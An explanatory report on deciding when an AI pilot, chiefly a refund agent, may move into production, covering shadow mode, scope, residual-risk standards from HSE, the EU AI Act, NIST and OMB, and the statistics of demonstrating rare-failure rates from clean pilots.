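# What Evidence Justifies Moving an AI Pilot into Production

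## What changes when an AI pilot goes into production

An AI pilot is a time-limited trial of an artificial intelligence system in real work, with limits on who uses it, how much work it handles or what it is allowed to do. A hospital might try an image-reading tool on one kind of scan, or a shop might let an AI agent (a program that plans its own steps and operates other software) handle a few hundred refund requests a day. Production is ordinary use at the intended scale, without the pilot's limits. Before the system goes into production, someone has to judge whether the harm it could still do is acceptable at that scale. Much of the evidence for that judgement comes from the pilot, when the limits were still in force.

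The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which collects an inventory of federal uses of AI, draws a similar line. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) classifies a use as a pilot if an agency has deployed it in a limited test capacity, and as operational once the agency actively authorises it or uses it in its work. When an agency fully deploys a high-impact system (broadly, one that can significantly affect people's rights or safety), it must report four things that OMB does not require for a pilot: whether it tested the system first, whether anyone reviewed it independently, whether a fail-safe exists and whether people can appeal.

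For managers, ownership also changes. *AI That Actually Ships* (2026), a guide from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, lists a named owner, continuous monitoring and a rehearsed rollback (withdrawing the system and returning to the earlier arrangement) among the conditions for production. The guide calls a system "an unmanaged experiment wearing production clothes" if nobody tracks its technical health, quality and value.

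An AI system in production can still rely on people to step in. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners. In that study, 68% of production agents ran at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Practitioners had deliberately restricted the agents' autonomy to keep operations stable.

### Shadow mode

Some organisations begin in shadow mode, running the system on real cases without letting its outputs take effect. For an agent that can act on other software, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes shadow mode as a stage in which the agent receives real inputs but cannot write to outside systems or take irreversible actions.

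Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used shadow mode for software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software read 13,802 X-rays from general practitioners' referrals in June and July 2024, while clinical staff saw none of its output. The team wanted to decide which of the software's 124 possible findings should move an X-ray up the queue. A list of 18 findings caught 90.8% of known lung cancers and would have flagged 10.8% of the referrals. A list of 41 caught 97.3% but would have flagged 37.9%. The clinicians chose a list of 32, which caught 95.9% and would have flagged 21.6%. Shadow mode let them make that choice before it affected any patient's care.

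However, shadow mode left gaps in the evidence. Two months was too short to learn which of the new patients had cancer, so the team measured catch rates on a separate set of 1,282 patients with confirmed disease. Because the software's output stayed hidden, it could not mislead anyone, but the exercise also gave no evidence of how radiologists would behave once they could see it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of deployment in healthcare, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), who found that researchers use different names for silent trials like this one, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow.

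A pilot's outputs have real effects. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and AI agents share, distinguishes three modes. In shadow mode, the system records its results but doesn't deliver them. In trial mode, a person reviews every result. In production, people often review only a sample. Under such a scheme, moving from trial to production often reduces the share of results that people check, possibly just as the number of cases rises.

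### Risk, controls and residual risk

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines risk in the classical way, as the probability that an agent violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic. A plain count of failures treats a refund agent that misspells a customer's name the same as one that pays a fraudster. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide rare but severe harm.

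A control is any technical or human safeguard that prevents, catches or repairs a harmful action. For a refund agent, a cap on the refund amount prevents large mistaken payments, a reviewer catches some bad refunds before they are paid, and a recovery process gets some of the money back afterwards. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. This definition is standard in security work and nearly matches the *residual risk* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency. An organisation compares residual risk with its risk limit, the amount of risk it declared acceptable before it knew the results.

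Controls have limited capacity. Reviewers who easily keep up with a pilot may fall behind in production, so the same safeguard can leave much more risk at the larger scale. A statement about residual risk is meaningful only if it specifies what the system does, at what volume, and who oversees it.

### The six parts of scope

That description is the system's scope. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, argues that an organisation should decide about a use of AI at a proposed scope, since a single score for the idea as a whole leaves open what the system may actually do. Scope in this sense has six parts:

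- Authority: what the system may do. Srivastava orders four levels, from recommending, through executing after approval, to executing alone up to a cap and executing alone without one.
- Human review: whether a person checks every case, a sample of cases or none.
- Transaction limits: the largest single action the system may take, such as a maximum refund.
- Volume: how many cases it handles in a day.
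- Setting: the environment in which it works, including the other software it can reach.
- Affected people: whose money, health or rights depend on the result.

Changing any of the six creates a new proposal, and only some of the evidence from the old scope may apply to it.

The clearest example is the tool's authority. Suppose a shop is considering three ways to use a refund tool. In the first, the tool recommends and an employee decides whether to pay, so a wrong recommendation costs money only if the employee follows it. In the second, the tool issues each refund once an employee approves it. A tired or hurried approver may then be the last safeguard, and the tool needs access to the payment system, which could be misused by mistake or by an attacker. In the third, the tool issues refunds alone up to a cap, and a wrong decision leads to a wrong payment unless an automatic check stops it.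 The model and its score on a test of refund decisions could be identical in all three, but Srivastava treats them as three candidates that need separate evidence.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) similarly advises organisations to decide in advance which of an agent's decisions a person reviews before they take effect, which a person reviews afterwards and which the agent makes alone. One deployment can combine these levels of review. In an example from Shahid and colleagues, an agent proposes a goodwill credit above a policy threshold, which sends the case to a human reviewer. The reviewer changes the amount, the new amount crosses a second threshold, and another reviewer joins before a second agent pays the customer.

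### The refund scenario

Srivastava also gives a numerical example of a proposal to expand a refund pilot. Because the figures are invented and nobody has yet tested the framework's thresholds in the field, the example illustrates the reasoning but doesn't show how often real refund agents make errors.

| Quantity | Value in the scenario |
|---|---|
| Volume in the pilot | 300 refund cases a day |
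| Proposed volume | 1,644 refund cases a day |
| Unsafe attempts | 1% of actions |
| Loss for each unsafe attempt that gets through | $200 |
| Risk limit | $300,000 a year |
| Human review capacity | 600 reviews a day |
| Bad cases that reviewers catch among those they examine | 85% |

An unsafe attempt is a refund that should not go out, whether the cause is an ordinary error or deliberate abuse. Reviewers look at cases before payment. They have time to examine every case in the pilot, but at the proposed volume they would have time for only a sample. Volume is the only part of the scope that the proposal explicitly changes, but the increase would also change human review. A committee that looked only at the pilot's record might not notice this.

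### Expand, extend, change or stop

When a pilot reaches its planned end, committees often ask whether to "continue", which can mean either extending the pilot or expanding it. Extending keeps the pilot running at the same scope, for example for another two months at 300 cases a day. Expanding increases the scope, for example to 1,644 cases a day. A clean record so far is a fair argument for extending, because an extension provides more evidence without increasing daily exposure. It is a much weaker argument for expanding, because the system then affects more customers and fewer of their cases reach a reviewer. If a committee votes to "continue" and the operations team then raises the volume, the organisation has expanded the pilot without anyone having considered whether the evidence supports it.

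The organisation can also stop, or change the proposal, for example by lowering the refund cap, adding reviewers or keeping the volume below what it had planned. The four possible outcomes of a pilot (expand, extend, change or stop) correspond to the actions that Srivastava presents to executives as "Deploy/Scale", "Extend pilot with constraints", "Redesign" and "Stop".

Srivastava uses invented cases to illustrate the possible outcomes. A refund tool that only recommends refunds qualifies for expansion. A version that pays refunds after approval must be changed, because its risk at the proposed scope is too high even with every required control in place. A version that pays refunds on its own may run only in shadow mode for now, and its proposal for live use must also be changed. An assistant for reconciling accounts continues its pilot at the same scope because there is too little evidence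 either way. A use is stopped if it is prohibited at every level of authority, or if it fails the value test and no better design is in view. When a team changes a proposal, Srivastava treats the smaller version as a new candidate and screens it again, so approval of the earlier pilot does not carry over.

### Capability and readiness

A team that wants to expand a pilot will usually have a good task score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) distinguishes capability, which is what an agent can do under test, from readiness, which is whether an organisation can deploy it safely, lawfully and accountably at a defined production scope. The task score measures capability, but the decision to expand requires readiness. An agent can solve its tasks well and still be unready because nobody monitors it, owns it, has approved it or can roll it back.

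A task score does not measure what happens when the agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, although high-severity violations were rare and the newest models broke the rules least. Those tests covered only 26 tasks, after the team excluded others with known errors. The researchers conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. This conclusion closely fits the refund tool, since a person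 can catch an assistant's mistakes before they take effect.

Rabanser and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks, and ordinary development work often omits them too. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience and similar properties. They add that the field has no widely accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough, so two organisations that both say an agent passed their tests may have tested it very differently.

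Bousetouane tested agents over 10,000 turns of healthcare and finance conversations designed to provoke failures. The strongest model failed on 49.0% of turns when it had weak instructions and few guardrails. A mid-level model with clear instructions, well-specified tools and fuller guardrails failed on 0.5%. The weakest model still failed on 52.1% with the better setup, so a system also needs a sufficiently capable model. These rates don't predict failure rates in production. Bousetouane also works at ProofAgent.ai, and the study used his own ProofAgent software to create the tests and score the answers, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Still, the size of the difference suggests that a better model alone doesn't make a system ready.

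The remaining gap concerns the people who check the work. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, an agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident it was. A rule accepted answers above a confidence cut-off and sent the rest to a clinician. The researchers chose the cut-off on one set of cases, then kept it fixed and checked on different cases whether agent and clinician together reached a target of 76% correct.

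OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.8% working alone and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored 72.5%, a difference few buyers would care about. To meet the target, however, GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. This gap can arise when one agent's stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so clinicians spend less time reviewing correct answers. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers could therefore take on more cases with Sonnet 5 than with GPT-5.4, even though their task scores are nearly equal. The review percentages also depend on an assumption about how often clinicians resolve the cases they review. If real reviewers resolved fewer, the same amount of review might no longer meet the target.

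## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

Chatrath and colleagues could measure how much review each agent needed to reach 76% correct, but not whether 76% was good enough for patients. Similarly, evidence can help a company estimate the residual risk of harm from expanding a pilot, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Five ways to draw the line

A fixed ceiling is a level of risk that nobody may exceed, whatever the benefit. The best-known figures come from the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, as unacceptable. For both groups, it treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. According to the risk consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the figure for workers because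 it was close to the risk people already ran in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. Risktec considers it lenient for oil and gas plants. Because the ceilings apply to each person, a company can't keep its total risk low by concentrating the danger on a few people.

A company that is already below a ceiling has no reason to improve. British law therefore also requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for sites with major chemical hazards and has since withdrawn, has the operator explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it has not done so. The operator must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

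The guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that the cost of a measure could reach ten times its benefit before becoming grossly disproportionate. A barrier expected to prevent 0.01 deaths over its lifetime would have a benefit of £16,500. At the full factor of ten, the operator would have to install it if it cost less than £165,000.

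Another approach is to require a machine to do no worse than people do now. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found this standard in UN, EU, German and British rules for automated vehicles. Under the UN and EU rules, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than in a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refers to "careful and competent human drivers". This test is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired or drunk. For a refund tool, the baseline would be the error rate of trained clerks on the same cases, which many shops have probably never measured.

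Medical regulation often weighs risk against benefit. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk. If a risk fails those criteria and reducing it further is impracticable, the manufacturer may still accept it by showing that the benefits of the intended use outweigh it. A heart valve can pass this test even if some patients die from the operation to implant it, because more would die without it. This reasoning is easiest to defend when the same person bears the risk and receives the benefit, as with the valve.

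Finally, an organisation can set a yearly loss budget, such as the $300,000 limit in Srivastava's refund scenario. At $200 for each bad refund, that limit allows 1,500 a year, or about four a day. At the proposed volume, staying within the budget depends on how many unsafe attempts the shop's controls stop.

Applied to the refund agent, the five standards might look like this:

| Standard | A possible rule for the refund agent |
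|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | No customer faces more than a set chance of losing a valid refund, whatever the shop saves |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The shop adds reviewers unless their cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm they prevent |
| No worse than current practice | The agent makes no more bad decisions per 1,000 cases than careful clerks |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Faster refunds for honest customers outweigh the harm from mistakes |
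| Yearly loss budget | Bad refunds cost less than $300,000 a year |

These standards can lead to different decisions about the same pilot. An agent that makes fewer bad payments than the clerks could still exceed the loss budget if the clerks would have exceeded it too. Rejecting the agent would then leave the shop with the worse alternative. An agent could also stay within the budget even though the shop has ignored a cheap safeguard that would halve the losses.

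### Acceptable, tolerable and unreasonable risk

HSE distinguishes "acceptable" from "tolerable" risk, though people often use the words as synonyms. If a risk is broadly acceptable, a company can usually justify it by following up-to-date good practice. A tolerable risk is higher. People put up with it to secure a benefit, on the understanding that the company has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically. An unacceptable risk is higher still, and the company must reduce it almost regardless of cost.

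This use of "tolerable" comes from a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In 1986 Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and argued that the evaluation should be based on public opinion. HSE later extended the approach to other industries.

Vehicle engineers tend to define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase Waymo also uses for its driverless cars. Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute notions of safety, which allow no risk, from relative notions, which allow a sufficiently low risk. They found both in the German rules. One provision requires the authorities to revoke a permit if they cannot rule out danger to life and limb. Read literally, this would prohibit any automated vehicle. Another provision allows a vehicle that doesn't significantly add to the ordinary danger of local traffic.

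If a committee approves a refund agent because the risk is "acceptable", it should say whether it means that the shop has done enough, or that it will tolerate the losses for now as long as the team keeps reducing them.

### What the rules require

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and credit. Under paragraph 5, the provider (usually the developer) must take measures so that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. A low overall risk therefore does not excuse an unacceptable risk from a single hazard. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control, where appropriate, those it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information they need. The current text is on the European Commission's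 *Article 9* page.

Article 9 doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who decides, although the provider runs the risk management process. An early draft would have required providers to reduce risk as far as possible. Legislators dropped that wording, and legal scholars disagree about whether the final text lets a provider weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them that July. Cooley, a law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which made the change, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance. The Act does not list deciding refunds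 as a high-risk use, so the shop would probably have to set its own standard even after those dates.

In the US, NIST offers voluntary guidance, which it is updating. In *Manage*, the part of its AI risk framework about responding to risks, NIST asks organisations to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should proceed. An organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. NIST advises it to document the residual risks to users and to the organisations that acquire the system, including risks it has transferred, because a transfer may protect only the company. If the shop insures itself against lawsuits over leaked bank details, its customers are just as exposed as before.

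NIST lets organisations decide how much risk is acceptable, within applicable laws and industry norms. In its framework, NIST (2023) advises using human judgement to choose precise thresholds. It also recommends that a broad set of interested parties inform the decision to deploy.

US federal agencies have firmer obligations. Successive OMB memos set minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI (Friedler and Selbst, 2026). OMB's current memo, from 2025, applies them to high-impact uses. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* lists testing before deployment, continued monitoring, human oversight and public accountability among them. An agency can waive a practice but must now disclose the waiver publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. The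 memo relaxes the minimum practices for pilots of limited scale and duration, so an agency may not have to meet all of them until it expands a pilot.

The memo prescribes steps but sets no numerical limit on risk, so a lot depends on which uses count as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't count as high-impact. The EU, however, treats many hiring systems as high-risk. The same tool could therefore need formal risk management in the EU and much less in the US, even though applicants might face the same risk of an unfair rejection.

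### The expected-loss argument

Since the rules leave the amount open, many companies will turn to a calculation. The argument for a loss budget goes roughly as follows:

1. The company can express every harm the system might do in money.
2. It can estimate how often each harm will occur at the proposed scope.
3. The average yearly loss, found by multiplying each harm's cost by its frequency and adding the results, captures everything important about the risk.
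4. The company is entitled to accept that loss, including any part that falls on other people.
5. The average yearly loss is below the company's limit.
6. Therefore, the risk is acceptable.

The argument makes a committee state its assumptions, and it can stop the committee from spending heavily on a trivial risk while neglecting a serious one. However, a pilot mainly provides evidence about frequencies and the resulting total. The claims about money, averages and entitlement are partly ethical, so more pilot data cannot settle them.

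#### Can the company price all the harms together?

The refund scenario counts only refunds that should not go out. When the agent wrongly refuses an honest customer, the shop keeps the money, so its accounts would show the mistake as a saving. Other harms are hard to price. A leak of bank details might do customers a great deal of harm but cost the shop little. If the agent refuses refunds more often to people from one neighbourhood, the unfairness is a harm beyond the money they lose.

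A defender of pricing harm can reply that refusing to do so doesn't avoid the trade-off, since any limited budget for safety implies some price. HSE openly put one on preventing a death. The reply is good for small and frequent harms, but HSE uses such prices only for risks below its ceiling and regards cost-benefit analysis as inapplicable in the unacceptable region above it.

A company can copy this arrangement by setting a separate limit on the risk of severe harms. The shop might count losses from mistaken payments against its $300,000 budget, but refuse to expand if the risk of a large data leak exceeds a set limit, however much money the agent saves. That limit needs to be a number above zero, because no test can show that a leak is impossible, and a rule against any risk would block every system.

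#### Do the people exposed have a say?

Adding up gains and losses can hide who bears the losses. Suppose the agent saves the shop $500,000 a year and costs customers $100,000 in refunds they should have received. The total looks favourable, but the customers didn't agree to the exchange and may not know it happened. Buying from the shop is weak evidence of consent if they didn't know software would decide their refunds, or if every competitor uses the same software.

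One reply is that if the shop pays the wronged customers in full, plus something extra for the delay, they may end up no worse off. Compensation works best for harms that are financial, reversible and easy to detect. It cannot make up for a patient's death, and it does little for a customer who gives up after a refusal and never complains. To reach such customers, the shop would have to search for its own mistakes instead of waiting for appeals.

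An outside body, such as a regulator, an ethics board or a panel of customers, could also judge the risk on behalf of the people who bear it. It would have less to gain than the company from expanding the pilot, but such bodies often depend on the company for information, and their approval is not the same as consent from each person affected. Outside approval is most useful where asking everyone would be impractical and the harm is too serious for the company to judge alone.

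#### Does an average capture rare disasters?

Suppose one refund agent makes 1,000 bad payments of $200 every year. Another loses nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs $20 million. Both have an expected loss of $200,000 a year, which is under the shop's limit. The shop can manage the first agent's losses, but the second agent could bankrupt it, and a two-month pilot of the second agent would almost certainly show no losses.

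Software can plausibly behave like the second agent. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware often fails at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures are systematic because they originate in the design and recur whenever the same conditions arise. If a fraudster discovers wording that makes a refund agent pay, the same wording may work thousands of times in a night. Khlaaf also calls estimating the likelihood of AI system failures an open problem, which weakens the claim that the company knows its failure frequencies.

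HSE has a separate test for large accidents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. At that frequency, an accident that kills 50 people causes an expected 0.01 deaths a year. The expected number is the same at a site where 100 workers each have an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. The large accident is at the limit of what HSE would tolerate, even though each worker's risk is only a tenth of the limit for individuals.

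Averages are still useful. In its ALARP guidance, HSE came to prefer the expected number of deaths over formulas that gave extra weight to large accidents, after researchers questioned those formulas. A company could sensibly set a separate limit on catastrophic losses, then use averages to compare safeguards against the remaining risk. For the refund agent, a daily cap on total payments would do more to limit the $20 million failure than a small improvement in accuracy.

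### Limited, justified and open to revision

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding account of when people should accept residual risk. It covers autonomous robots that keep learning after release, and assumes that no method will make them match human values perfectly. Some failures are therefore inevitable, but the paper treats the remaining risk as acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision.

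A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm it could cause. Assessing it means considering the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small risks could accumulate. On this view, a frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily contain and repair it, but the risk of an irreversible catastrophe isn't acceptable just because its probability is low.

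To justify a risk, an organisation has to consider who bears it, who has the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. Here van Lier and colleagues draw on the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. Customers may put up with a technology because they lack information or alternatives, but that doesn't make its risks fair. Even if a refund agent's losses were very low, its risks could be unjustified if nearly all its mistakes fell on customers who cannot write fluent English.

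The judgement must also remain open to revision. The researchers give the example of playground equipment that was safe when built but now burns children because summers have become hotter. A refund agent could likewise become riskier if fraudsters learn how it behaves or the shop starts selling more expensive goods.

These conditions address consent and catastrophe, which the expected-loss argument leaves out. The researchers want risks reduced "as far as reasonably possible", which raises the same question about cost that HSE answers with gross disproportion, but they give no numerical threshold. They haven't tested the framework on a deployment, and leave applying it to systems based on language models for future work. For a refund agent, the framework is more useful as a list of questions for the committee than as a way to calculate a limit.

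### Why the limit comes first

Suppose the shop finishes its pilot and projects a loss of $340,000 a year after expansion. If it had already set a limit of $300,000, the proposal fails and the team has to change it. Without a limit, someone could suggest that $350,000 is reasonable for a business of this size. They might be right, but by then the team has spent months on the agent and knows which number would let it proceed, so nobody can tell whether the limit reflects the shop's view of the risk or its wish to expand.

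The AI Act includes a version of this safeguard. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" before the systems go on the market or into service.

A dollar figure alone allows a similar manoeuvre, so the shop also has to say in advance which harms count, over what period and at what scope, and how certain it wants to be. For example, its best estimate of the yearly loss might be $280,000, while the upper bound, the highest figure compatible with the data at 95% confidence, is $700,000. The agent would pass if the limit applied to the best estimate and fail if it applied to the upper bound, so a committee that chooses between them afterwards is in effect choosing the result.

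Van Lier and colleagues require the judgement to stay open to revision, and NIST advises organisations to review their risk tolerances regularly in the light of monitoring. This is in some tension with fixing a limit, but an organisation can do both if it revises the limit in response to new information about the harm. If the shop learns that each bad refund also costs $50 in bank fees, it should update its loss estimate. If customers suffer more from delays than expected, it may need a stricter limit. A disappointing result is not in itself a reason to raise the limit. If the shop does want to raise it, it can make that a separate decision, with written reasons and approval from someone outside the project.

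### Who may accept a risk for others

The standards differ on who decides how much risk is acceptable. NIST's framework leaves the decision largely to the organisation, which should document who makes it. Under the AI Act, the provider usually makes the first judgement. For major chemical hazards in Britain, the operator argues that its risks are low enough, and a team of HSE inspectors decides whether it has shown this. For automated vehicles, the UK Parliament gave a government minister the task of setting the safety principles.

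The case for outside judgement becomes stronger as more of the harm falls on outsiders. The shop's finance director can reasonably accept a loss of $300,000 because the money belongs to the shop, but cannot accept the risk of a data leak or a wrongful refusal on the customers' behalf. Accepting those risks requires the customers' informed agreement, a standard set by law or a regulator, or at least a review by people who represent the customers and have the power to reject them.

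Even when only its own money is at risk, the shop should choose carefully who decides. The manager of the refund project knows the system best but may also have the most to gain from expansion. It would be better for the project team to present the evidence and a named executive to accept or reject the risk. That executive should answer for the losses and be able to stop the agent. The approval should cover only the proposed scope, so raising the refund cap later would require a new approval.

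## What a small pilot can show about rare failures and larger scale

Suppose the shop decides that the refund agent may leak one customer's bank details to another at most once a year. During a 30-day pilot at 300 cases a day, the agent handles 9,000 cases without a leak, though at the scenario's rate of 1% those cases would include about 90 ordinary unsafe attempts. After expansion, the agent would handle 1,644 cases a day, or 600,060 a year. The shop needs to know how many leaks a year at that volume would be consistent with a pilot that had none.

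### The upper bound after a clean pilot

Let p be the probability of a leak in any one case. Assume that p never changes and that the cases are independent, so a leak in one makes a leak in another neither more nor less likely. Each case is then clean with probability 1 − p, and all n cases are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the leak rate at which only 5% of such pilots would be clean:

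(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 9,000 clean cases, the bound is about 1 in 3,000. At 600,060 cases a year, that rate would produce about 200 leaks.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives a shortcut. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Srivastava cites a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, for this "rule of three". With 30 clean cases, the shortcut gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. With 9,000, the two answers are almost identical.

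| Clean cases | Time needed at 300 a day | Upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a year at the proposed volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 day | 1 in 100 | 6,000 |
| 9,000 | 30 days | 1 in 3,000 | 200 |
| 27,000 | 90 days | 1 in 9,000 | 67 |
| 109,500 | 1 year | 1 in 36,600 | 16 |
| 1.8 million | 16 years | 1 in 600,000 | 1 |

To rule out more than one leak a year, the shop would need about 1.8 million cases without a leak, or three years of work at the proposed volume. Any system would need about three years at full scale without a failure to rule out more than one failure a year.

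The figure of 200 leaks a year is an upper bound, not a forecast, and the agent might never leak anything. But if its true rate were 1 in 10,000, it would leak 60 times a year after expansion, and 41% of 30-day pilots would still be clean. Provided the team fixed the pilot's length in advance, a true rate above the bound would produce a clean pilot at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

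One leak during the pilot would raise the upper bound from 200 leaks a year to about 316. Even the best estimate, 67 a year, would be far above the shop's limit.

Whether 9,000 cases are enough depends on how bad the failure is. If each failure cost $200, 200 a year would cost $40,000, well within the shop's $300,000 budget. The shop can therefore learn something useful about small, frequent losses from a month-long pilot, but almost nothing about leaks.

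### The limits of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied this problem for requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They asked what someone should believe about software after watching it run without a failure. They found that, for an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, software that has run without failure for time t0 has a t0/(t0 + t) chance of running without failure for a further time t.

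After any period without a failure, the chance of going equally long again without one is therefore 50%. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years, before giving a 50% chance to a billion more.

For the refund agent, the formula gives even odds that the next 9,000 cases will be clean, and the agent would handle that many in five and a half days at the proposed volume. The chance of a whole year without a leak would be 9,000/609,060, or about 1.5%. This is pessimistic because the shop knows something about its agent. The formula also uses only one of several ways to represent ignorance mathematically. Littlewood and Strigini concede that critics could dispute their choice, but they argue that no such objection would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

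The RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the US caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

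Even that assumes a perfect record. If the cars actually caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, over about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. More frequent harms are easier to test. After 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months of driving, the fleet could show that it matched the human rate of reported injuries.

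Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, objected on a mailing list in 2025 that a fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, could cover 8.8 billion miles, another of the report's totals, in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report concerned whether to allow mass operation at all. A company that needs mass operation to collect the evidence exposes the public to the risk before it has that evidence. The shop could likewise collect 1.8 million cases in three years at full volume, but its customers would meanwhile run the risk that the evidence was supposed to rule out.

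Another option is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate protection. The shop could similarly have the payment system look up bank details itself, without giving the agent access to them. The risk of a leak would then depend much less on how the agent behaves, and the shop would no longer need 1.8 million cases to show that the risk is acceptable.

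### Adding evidence from outside the pilot

A team usually knows something about a system's safety before testing it in operation. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) respond to Kalra and Paddock by examining how much road testing adds to the confidence that developers can justify beforehand. That confidence might come from simulation, or from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car.

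Their technique is called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and some will be guesses. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The calculation uses the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement.

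*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives an example in which developers want 95% confidence that a car causes at most one fatal event per 100 million miles. Before testing, they are already 90% confident that the car meets a goal 100 times stricter. They therefore need 75.5 million miles without a fatal event, about a quarter of what the rule of three would require.

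The same calculation works for the refund agent. Suppose the shop is 90% confident before the pilot that the agent would leak at most once a century at the proposed volume. In the least favourable case, it assigns the remaining 10% to a leak rate just above the limit of one a year. The shop would need about 453,000 clean cases to reach 95% confidence, instead of 1.8 million. At 300 cases a day, that would still take four years. The 9,000 cases it has would raise its confidence from 90% to about 90.1%.

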